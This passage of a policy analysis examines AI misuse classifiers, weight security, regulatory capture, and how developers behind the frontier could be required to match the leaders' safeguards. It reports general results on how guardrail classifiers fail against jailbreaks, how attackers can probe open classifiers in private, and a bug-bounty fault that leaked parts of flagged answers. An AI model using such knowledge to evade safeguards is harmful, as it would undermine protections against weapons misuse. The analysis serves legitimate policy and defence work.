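Licensing could work faster, but the leaders don't seem to offer their best classifiers for sale. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for screening AI conversations and left out Anthropic's because other companies can't use it separately from Anthropic's models. If Anthropic ran its classifier as a service, rivals would have to send Anthropic their users' conversations. If it gave them copies instead, more people could leak the classifier. A licence also couldn't supply a ready-made probe, since the customer would have to train one on its own model.

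### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some developers give classifiers away. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that checks whether a request or an answer falls into one of a fixed set of harmful categories. Google's ShieldGemma also applies defined safety policies. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and one version can check an answer while the main model is still generating it.

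OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier that takes a policy written by the developer using it and reasons about whether a conversation breaks that policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), which compares several open classifiers, notes that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so the testers had to write one. *TRACE* (2026) lists the size and training data of these classifiers and of newer ones such as YuFeng-XGuard.

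| Classifier | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Users can add categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2 or 9 billion | 10,500 | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Not stated | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6 to 8 billion | 1.19 million | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 billion (also 120 billion) | Not stated | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2.80 million | Yes |

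Classifiers take fairly little computation to run. If a main model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, passing every token through an 8-billion-parameter classifier adds about 4% to the computation. Waibl and colleagues found that specialised classifiers were typically about five times faster than general models such as GPT-5.4 doing the same job. The best models of each kind detected 93–96% of harmful content, with similarly few false alarms.

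This is an improvement on the results in an earlier study in the same series, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which found that general models consistently beat specialised commercial systems and judged none of the five commercial systems good enough for high-stakes use. Waibl and colleagues still found general models better at detecting jailbreaks on three of four datasets, but the closed frontier models among them cost ten to a hundred times as much as the specialised classifiers.

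An overall detection rate, however, is a poor measure of how well a classifier catches requests about weapons. Only 100 of the 1,100 harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' main dataset concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A classifier could miss half of these, catch everything else and still score about 95%. The dataset also leaves out borderline requests, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show how a classifier would treat a working virologist's questions.

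Open classifiers can do much worse on unfamiliar requests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public sources and only 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in its training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since about half of them presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. A large drop isn't inevitable, as the gap for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 was only 6.5 points.

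The Llama Guard models in Young's test caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts. These results probably make the models look worse than they are, because about three-quarters of the harmful prompts came from collections of jailbreaks, and Meta has a separate small classifier for those. But a developer that installed Llama Guard alone would have had very little protection against the attacks Young used.

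*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is the closest open copy of Anthropic's method. A team from the American company Astroware AI and an Indian university wrote rules covering 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million examples from them. For every harmful subcategory, they paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. They released the trained classifiers in July 2026, about eighteen months after Anthropic's first paper, and describe them as the first open version of the approach.

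In its developers' own tests on seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The 4.3% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because benchmarks contain many more difficult cases than ordinary traffic. HaloGuard screens only requests, so it can't stop a harmful answer once a request has got through. It shows that outsiders can reproduce much of the method, but it doesn't yet show that they can match the protection.

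A developer that downloads a classifier still has to write detailed rules on weapons, set thresholds that suit its own users and decide what to do about people who trigger it repeatedly. It also has to connect the classifier correctly to the rest of its system. During Anthropic's first bug bounty, a fault in the system around the classifier let attackers see up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

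Attackers can also study an open classifier in private. When they attack a company's service, the company can see their failed attempts and close their accounts. With a downloaded copy, they can fail as often as they like before the company sees anything. A developer can retrain its copy on private data and add a probe, but an attack on the public version may still work on the modified one. Openness has benefits too, since it allowed Young and other researchers to find weaknesses that developers can now fix. (On a downloaded model, a user can simply remove the classifier.)

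### Secret methods and a duty to match

A regulator could require developers to use a certain method, such as a particular type of classifier, or to achieve a certain result, such as resisting a particular set of attacks. It can't reasonably require a secret method, because rivals can't install something they have never seen, and the regulator would have to publish the secret to write the rule.

The regulator could avoid this by requiring "a misuse classifier" without giving details, but then Llama Guard would meet the requirement just as Anthropic's system would.

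A rule that requires a certain result, as many American pollution limits do, doesn't require anyone to reveal a method. It can still be unfair if the result depends on a secret that others can't reproduce. For example, Anthropic might have found an unusual way to train its probes that no rival would discover for years.

Claude and GPT both resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, so their resistance to those attacks seems unlikely to depend on a technique that only one developer has. But Timm and colleagues' claim that publicly described methods are enough remains a prediction until a laggard meets the leaders' standard using them, and both leaders could have private techniques that matter more than the published ones.

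When only one developer has reached a result, the regulator could wait for a second developer to match it, as under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, or make the leader license its method for a reasonable fee, as standards bodies often ask patent owners to do. Compulsory licensing would speed up copying, but would also weaken the leader's incentive to invent the method and increase the risk that attackers learn how it works. It seems best to save it for cases where the harm is very serious and rivals have tried and failed to find another way.

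Rules that require safeguards to achieve a given result also need good tests. Scores on familiar prompts can be misleading, as Qwen3Guard's were. If a regulator reused a published test every six months, developers could train their classifiers to pass it without making them much better at stopping real attackers. The regulator should use new attacks each time and keep some of them private.

### Why weight security takes longer to copy

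RAND's lists of measures for securing model weights are public, so secrecy isn't the main obstacle for laggards. But they may still need years to implement those measures.

A developer can improve a classifier every week, but security has to cover every copy of a model's weights, including those researchers use for experiments and those on a cloud company's computers. Restricting access to these copies may mean replacing equipment and changing how hundreds of people work. It also slows research, which gives staff a reason to ask for exceptions.

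Money helps less with security than with classifiers. A rich company can quickly hire more people to write synthetic data, but it can't quickly hire many engineers who have experience defending against intelligence agencies, because few exist. It may also have to wait for secure hardware. If delivery took nine months, installation six and testing six, the project would take 21 months even with an unlimited budget, whereas a classifier project with three months of training and two of testing would take five.

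Progress in preventing theft is also harder to check. Attackers in a bug bounty can test a classifier thousands of times a day and report what works. A company can hire experts to attempt a theft, but each attempt takes much longer, and their failure doesn't prove that a foreign intelligence agency would fail. A laggard therefore gets less information about which security measures to improve first.

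Renting a large cloud company's data centres may help a developer, because it gets some of the protection the company has already built, such as guarded buildings and secure servers. The developer would still have to control its own staff and software. Protection at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, may not yet exist for anyone to buy or copy.

These differences matter for deadlines. A developer might match a leader's classifier results in six months, but if it started work on much stronger weight security when it finished training a model, it would probably replace the model before the work was done. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some organisations already use risk forecasts to plan when they will need each safeguard. A regulator could do the same and announce the security level for a given capability a year or two before it expects any developer to reach that capability.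 Laggards would then have time to order equipment and hire staff before they had a model worth stealing.

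## Firm size and the charge of protecting incumbents

A small developer may know how to copy a leader's safeguards but be unable to afford them. Strong safeguards carry fixed costs, which stay about the same however many customers a firm has, so they burden small firms more. Leading companies also help write the rules, and critics of AI regulation object that these companies can press for requirements that they already meet and small competitors can't, and so be shielded from competition. This is usually called regulatory capture. It is a particular worry for a leading-developer benchmark, which would require every developer to match the leader's practice.

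### The accusation against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to Gizmodo, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025). 404 Media expects some critics of the AI industry to agree with Sacks that AI companies use fear to get rules that favour incumbents.

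Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker also criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Amodei responded on X to Baker's comments and also addressed regulatory capture. Amodei said Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while advantaging smaller competitors". He said many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most capable models. Anthropic's policy also recommends that whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work.

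Nobody outside the company can settle what its motives are, but anyone can check whether a proposed law exempts small firms.

Kahn sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. He accepts that big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and frontier AI has so few firms that losing one or two would matter.

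### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out this theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* and compare the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it can pay off immediately even if every rival stays in business. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

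Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, work out who gains and who loses. In the simplest case, where all firms take the market price as given and respond to it equally strongly, the price rises by

Δp = (s × a + (1 − s) × b) / (1 + d/e)

Here s is the leader's market share, a and b are the increases in the leader's and the rivals' costs of producing one more unit, and d and e measure how strongly demand and supply respond to price. The leader gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

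The table below applies the formula to three imaginary rules. It assumes that the leader has 60% of the market, that d is half of e, and that a safeguard adds $1 to the cost of each unit sold.

| Rule | Rise in leader's cost | Rise in rivals' cost | Rise in price | Leader's gain per unit | Rivals' gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must adopt a safeguard the leader already has | $0 | $1 | $0.27 | $0.27 | −$0.73 |
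| Everyone must adopt a new safeguard | $1 | $1 | $0.67 | −$0.33 | −$0.33 |
| Only the leader must adopt a new safeguard | $1 | $0 | $0.40 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |

The first rule is a leading-developer benchmark, which benefits the leader. The third, which resembles the exemptions Amodei describes, has the opposite effect. So the charge of capture can be true of one rule a company supports but not of another.

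The leader's gain under the first rule also depends on how much the safeguard costs to run. Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model. If running a model costs $10 per million tokens, rivals would pay an extra 10 cents and the price would rise by less than 3 cents, which would give the leader little reason to lobby for the rule.

The classic theory concerns variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, but the objection is mostly about fixed costs. Hiring a team of safety engineers doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so firms have no immediate reason to raise prices. Fixed costs instead protect incumbents by driving small firms out of the market or keeping them from entering it.

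A rule may be good even if a leading developer profits from it. Salop and colleagues point out that a regulation can benefit both the public and a group of producers, and in 1984 they found little decisive evidence that special interests alone explained rules such as those on food safety or pollution.

The leader's self-interest may even improve safeguards. A leader may hold back an improvement for fear of having to maintain it, but *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models an opposing incentive. If a regulator tightens the common standard whenever one firm finds a cheaper way to meet it, that firm has an extra reason to innovate, because the tighter standard will raise its rivals' costs. In some cases, this produces more clean technology than fixing the standard in advance.

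Puller's example is Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. In 1998, the US Department of Energy worried that setting the standard for one class of refrigerator at the more efficient firm's level might raise antitrust concerns. A leading-developer benchmark for AI would raise the same concern if only one company could meet it.

### Cement, apps and websites

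Evidence from other industries shows that regulation can keep new firms out. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement makers from 1980 to 1999. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments required all plants to get operating permits and new plants to go through a separate environmental certification as well. Fifteen plants entered the industry before the Amendments and four afterwards.

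Ryan couldn't directly observe the cost of entering the market, so he inferred it from how rarely firms entered given the profits they could expect. The average entry cost rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, while production costs did not change significantly. Existing firms gained because they had less competition. Buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air.

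The increase of about $40 million is much larger than the $5 million to $10 million that industry sources gave for certifying a new plant. Certification may also have caused delays and legal risk that the sources left out, or the model's estimate may include the effects of things other than the Amendments that discouraged entry after 1990.

The same Amendments created the best-performer floors for toxic pollutants, but EPA took 12 years to finalise the new limits for cement. Ryan's result therefore concerns paperwork that fell most heavily on newcomers, and it doesn't show what the floors did. AI incumbents release new models every few months, so a strict rule for new models would bind them too, whereas one for new developers would be much more like the cement case.

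Privacy law offers a test closer to software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new entries fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the loss included apps that people would have used.

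Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app it had already developed. The study's main weakness is that the GDPR covers anyone, anywhere, who handles Europeans' data, so there were few unaffected apps for comparison, and some of the decline may have had other causes.

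In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 websites and their suppliers of advertising, hosting and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers and the market was 17% more concentrated, because websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers. By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though in advertising it was still 6.3% higher.

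The recovery might mean that competition increased again, or that websites stopped worrying once they saw how few fines regulators were issuing. A co-author of the study told AdExchanger that Google and Facebook, the biggest suppliers, had gained relative to their rivals but lost business overall.

Broader evidence is more favourable to regulation. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, measured federal regulation of each industry from the text of the rules. They found that growth in regulation could not explain the long decline in new business activity. Regulation could still have large effects in particular industries, so this economy-wide result doesn't contradict Ryan.

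None of these percentages applies directly to frontier AI. The GDPR affected a market with millions of apps, many made by very small teams, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

### One safeguard programme at three firms

The cost of a leading safeguard programme isn't public. The table below reuses the earlier estimate for copying Anthropic's classifiers, in which the main fixed cost is a team of 15 specialists at $1 million each. It also assumes that each firm spends 40% of its revenue on running its models. The classifiers add 1% to that spending, according to Anthropic. All the other cost figures are assumptions.

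| Annual revenue | Fixed cost | Running cost | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $15.4 million | $0.2 million | $15.6 million | 31% |
| $500 million | $15.4 million | $2 million | $17.4 million | 3.5% |
| $50 billion | $15.4 million | $200 million | $215.4 million | 0.4% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest firm pays about 70 times as much as the largest. Weight security would widen the gap, because protecting one set of weights costs roughly the same however many people use the model. If it cost $40 million a year, it would take another 80% of the smallest firm's revenue but less than 0.1% of the largest firm's.

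The 31% depends heavily on the number of specialists. If the small firm could manage with three, perhaps because it offers one product in one language, its total would drop to about $3.6 million, or 7% of revenue. The largest firm would also need many more people to review suspicious accounts than the table includes.

Revenue may be the wrong measure of what a frontier developer can afford. If a firm earns $50 million but has spent $500 million of its investors' money on training a model, the programme would cost about 3% of what it spent on training. Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. If so, the cost of computing will keep far more small firms out of frontier AI than the cost of classifiers will.

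### Large companies with weak safeguards

Size doesn't explain the gaps between the developers that FAR.AI tested. Gemini and Grok did much worse than Claude and GPT, yet Google's parent company earns several times as much as Anthropic, and xAI is part of SpaceX. Meta, which got only a D+ from the Future of Life Institute, is also very large. Any of these companies could easily afford the programme in the table.

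FAR.AI didn't test any small developers, so its results don't show that small firms could match the leaders. Mistral, a much smaller company, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, though perhaps partly because it disclosed so little. The claim that fixed costs hurt small firms is still plausible, but it has little to do with the laggards that matter most at present.

The size of the competing firms weakens the conclusion that a strict benchmark would shield the leaders. Anthropic's and OpenAI's most serious American rivals are also very large companies, and a rule that made Google and xAI improve their classifiers would inconvenience them without driving them out of business.

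The claim that leading companies help to write the rules is better supported. The six companies whose leaders signed the White House accord agreed to establish standards together, and none of them is small. But the group includes Google, Meta and xAI, which would have good reason to argue for a lenient standard. Companies with weak safeguards are at least as likely to capture the rule-making as companies with strong ones. An industry-median benchmark would not prevent this, because the practices of a few large companies would largely determine the median.

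### Size thresholds in law

Some AI laws already place fewer requirements on smaller firms. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act requires reporting commitments under the Code of Practice to reflect differences in companies' size and capacity.

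SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a giant company can't avoid counting as large by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, and AI companies can grow very quickly. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annual revenue pace in August 2026 was more than seven times what it had been at the end of 2025. A developer that had revenue of $100 million last year and grew as fast would be earning at an annual rate of over $700 million by August, but would still count as small until January.

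A revenue threshold does the most harm when it exempts a small firm with a highly capable model, because all attackers who are willing to switch can use that firm, even if it has only 1% of the market.

Suppose the exemption saves the small firm $15.6 million a year but raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by half a percentage point. It then adds $50 million a year in expected harm, over three times the saving. If the model could contribute only to petty fraud, with an expected harm of $1 million a year, the exemption would be well worth having. The firm's revenue is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from revenue alone whether the exemption is worthwhile.

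A threshold based on training computation or spending comes closer, since more expensive models tend to be more capable. But a developer that finds a cheaper way to train, or improves a model someone else trained, could build a dangerous model and stay under the threshold.

### Helping small firms comply

Governments can give small firms more time to comply, but the GDPR's history suggests that notice alone isn't enough. Companies had two years between the law's adoption and its enforcement, yet Johnson and colleagues found that three-quarters of the initial drop in websites' use of suppliers came within two days of the deadline. A regulator could set intermediate deadlines, such as requiring written rules and basic classifiers after three months and test results that match the leader's after nine. Attackers could still use a model with weak safeguards during the extra time, so the delay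 would be hard to justify for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

Shared services would reduce each developer's fixed cost. If ten developers with revenue of $50 million each shared the team of 15 specialists, each would pay $1.5 million, or 3% of revenue, instead of $15 million. The team could write rules, generate training data, organise test attacks by outsiders and review suspicious accounts for all of them. Each developer would still have to train its own probe, and a jailbreak that beat the shared classifier might work on all ten models. Competitors would also have to trust the service with their users' conversations.

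A public subsidy could serve the same purpose without the shared weakness. Paying the whole $15.6 million for each of five small developers would cost a government $78 million a year. That would be cheap if it prevented even one serious attack, though the government would need to avoid paying for safeguards the firms would have bought anyway.

The most direct way to spare small firms is to base the duty on model capability, as Anthropic's recommendations to the industry do. A start-up would then owe weapons safeguards only if its model could significantly help someone build a weapon, regardless of how much the firm earned. In that case it would owe the same protection as Google, and the government could help it pay.

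## Duties for developers behind the frontier

If duties depend on what a model can do, a company behind the frontier doesn't need every safeguard today's strongest model needs. A capability-matched benchmark requires the company to match the safeguards leading developers apply to models with the same dangerous capability. If its model could help a novice make a known chemical weapon, the company must guard against that use as effectively as the leaders do. But if the model is poor at hacking, the company doesn't need the safeguards that leaders need for models that could break into a power grid.

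A developer could therefore be required to have full biological safeguards but hardly any cyber safeguards. Its duties don't depend on its rank in the industry. It could fall from fifth place to tenth and still have more duties than before, because its new model has passed a threshold that its old one hadn't.

### Thresholds in existing policies

Leading developers' policies already work much like this. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Among the policies that METR compared, G42's biological threshold refers to someone with only introductory biology experience, and one of Microsoft's refers to someone with a scientific or technical education. None of these thresholds expires once a certain number of rivals have passed it.

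Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July. Anthropic's protections include classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, bug bounties and extra security. The company promises to keep these measures "equally or more robust" over time. So other developers have a fairly definite standard to match for the capability these safeguards cover, even though Anthropic's newest models can do much more.

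The policies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, so the tenth model to pass a threshold counts as no less dangerous than the first. Amazon instead asks whether a model helps more than other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include rivals' chatbots, each new release makes the next one look safer. A capability-matched benchmark needs a fixed baseline, or developers behind the frontier could escape it by releasing their models later.

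xAI's policy shows how a developer can use capability to justify weaker safeguards. Outside tests had found its models worse than human professionals at realistic hacking tasks, so xAI relied on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks. That's reasonable if the tests were good, but only until xAI has a better model.

### Measured lags

Most estimates of how far followers lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one leading follower, GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

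| Source | Date of estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Through most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
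| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

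A lag in months can look more exact than it is. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026. That was about the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier (150.0) and GPT-5.1 less than five months earlier (149.7), so the lag depends on which of the two we compare it with. The uncertainty range around each score is also about ten points wide, which is more than the average gap of eight points between open and closed models.

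*How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months would be nearly eight. It also warns that testing open models through outside hosting companies may overstate the gap, because the models may perform worse there than they are capable of.

The cyber gap may have widened again since AISI's estimate. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI doesn't claim that followers will repeat these jumps on the same schedule. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another follower, Kimi K3, was significantly behind the newest models.

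Closed developers can be nearer the frontier than these averages suggest. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

None of these figures measures the lag in biology or chemistry. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities, and CAISI checked how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, not whether its answers are correct. A follower could be a year behind in biology because it left dangerous material out of its training data, or only a month behind because it trained on many scientific papers.

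Under a capability-matched benchmark, a model's distance from the threshold also matters more than its distance from the frontier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. A model well behind the best ones might still cross a threshold based on what it helps novices do. In cyber, GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the frontier, yet Epoch AI reports that it turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

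### Which year's safeguards to match

Suppose that in December 2026 developer F finishes a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 for models at this level of capability. F might have to match the safeguards the leader used in 2025, those the leader now uses for that capability, or all those the leader now uses for its strongest model.

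The table below assumes that F spends $100 million a year running its models. The classifier costs are based on Anthropic's figures of an extra 23.7% for its 2025 design and about 1% for its 2026 design. The security cost and the numbers of attackers are invented.

| What F must match | Extra cost per year | Successes among 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's safeguards of May 2025 | $23.7 million | 30 |
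| The leader's present safeguards for this capability | $1 million | 5 |
| The leader's present safeguards overall | $1 million, plus $40 million for stronger weight security | 5 |

The 2025 safeguards do badly because attackers have had 19 months to improve. A classifier trained only on jailbreaks from early 2025 would probably miss many later ones. It would also cost F more to run than the newer design.

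F could object that it should only have to match the level of protection achieved in 2025, using the cheapest design available. That would reduce its cost to about $1 million, but choosing the weaker standard would save it almost nothing. The case for the old standard would be stronger if defence had become more expensive since 2025, but classifiers have become much cheaper, though F would save less from this if its own model is cheap to run.

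A benchmark fixed to one date also keeps any exclusions that happened to be in force then. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that attackers were more likely to get unguarded access to the model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. If F only had to match the safeguards of 2025, it could still exclude these insiders even if Anthropic later reversed the change.

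Matching the leader's present safeguards overall has the opposite problem. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and attempt unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. These measures would do little for F, whose model can't automate AI research. In the table, they cost $40 million and stop no additional attackers.

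The leader's present safeguards for the same capability are therefore the best standard. A regulator would test how well the leader's current models resist novices who want help with known weapons, and ask F to match that result. If the leader later weakened its protection, the level it first applied could serve as a minimum, in line with Anthropic's promise not to go below that level.

This standard fits weight security less well. Weight security hasn't become cheaper as classifiers have, and AI has made attackers better at hacking, so F may need a later deadline for it.

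The choice of year would matter less for most followers than for F. If a developer reached the capability four months after the leader, attackers and defences would have changed much less in the meantime.

### The argument that equal models already exist

A developer behind the frontier can argue that its safeguards hardly matter, because if criminals can already use an equally capable model, another one gives them nothing new. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis, which means judging a system's risk in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

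The argument is sometimes correct, depending on how well existing models are guarded. Suppose 100 attackers all use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, and F releases an equally capable model that would stop 40% of them.

| Weakest equally capable model before F's release | Successes before | Successes after | Added by F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 95% of attackers | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Stops 50% of attackers | 50 | 60 | 10 |
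| Has no safeguards | 100 | 100 | 0 |

F would make the same argument in all three cases, but it would be right only in the last one. Even if a model with similar overall ability already exists, criminals may not be able to get the same help from it. For example, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking and GPT-5.2 overall, but it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, according to CAISI.

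The other reply is that every developer could make the same excuse. Suppose five equally capable models each stop 40% of attackers, so that 60 out of 100 succeed. Each developer could truthfully say that improving its own safeguards would change nothing, because attackers would move to the other four models. But if all five improved to 95%, only 5 attackers would succeed. A regulator that accepted the excuse from every developer would never achieve that reduction.

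The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition suggests a limit on F's argument. A rival's badly guarded commercial service is avoidable because a regulator could order the rival to improve it, but a model that people have already downloaded is unavoidable because nobody can recall the copies. F's argument should count only if such a model is as capable as F's in the relevant domain and has no working safeguards.

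Even then, F's model might add to the risk by being cheaper. AISI compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. At those prices, an attacker with $1,000 could attempt about 80 such tasks with Claude and about 3,600 with DeepSeek.

Anthropic promises that its risk reports will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. A regulator could ask the same of developers behind the frontier, so that the public would at least know how dangerous their models are.

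### When followers test too little

Capability matching depends on knowing what a follower's model can do, and followers often test less than leaders. CAISI notes that Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for hacking or safeguards. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared promise tests that bring out a model's full capabilities. The five that don't are from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, several of which are well behind the frontier.

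A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Even a small change in the setup can lower scores: CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Testing for dangerous abilities takes much more effort, because testers must account for a determined attacker who might retrain the model, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. A developer also has an incentive to test less thoroughly, since a high score would oblige it to add more safeguards.

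METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers in this position, and it starts with cheap tests. A developer can skip the expensive ones as long as its model meets three conditions:

- It scores below set limits on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and programming.
- It scores well below experts and leading models on simple tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
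- The developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank but lists scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. A cautious developer might set its limit at 15%. If its next model scored 16%, the developer would have to test thoroughly whether the model was dangerous, but it wouldn't need weapons safeguards immediately.

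If thorough tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, the developer must either add the matching safeguards or stop developing and deploying the model until they are in place. It must repeat the tests every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It also forecasts when its models will exceed the limits, which gives it time to prepare.

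The template's suggested limits are below the best models of early 2024, and most competitive followers have probably passed them. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129 and GLM-5.1 scored 150. The limits should rise only when thorough tests show that more capable models are still safe. A limit set at something like "a year behind the frontier" would, in December 2026, exempt models as capable as the best of December 2025, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had already introduced stronger safeguards.

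METR's template also lets a developer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general ability with that of an already tested model. A regulator could use the same comparison in reverse. If a follower's model is generally as capable as one that a leader guards against weapons misuse, the regulator could presume that the follower's model needs the same safeguards until the follower proves otherwise. The follower could then no longer save money by testing poorly.

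However, general ability is only a rough guide to risk. Claude Opus 4 scored 143 on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 a month earlier, before either company introduced its stronger safeguards. Perhaps o3 was less dangerous than its score suggests, or perhaps the two companies judged similar risks differently. A follower should therefore be able to rebut the presumption with thorough tests that independent experts have checked. A follower that would rather not pay for such tests can adopt the safeguards instead.

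## Developers that release model weights

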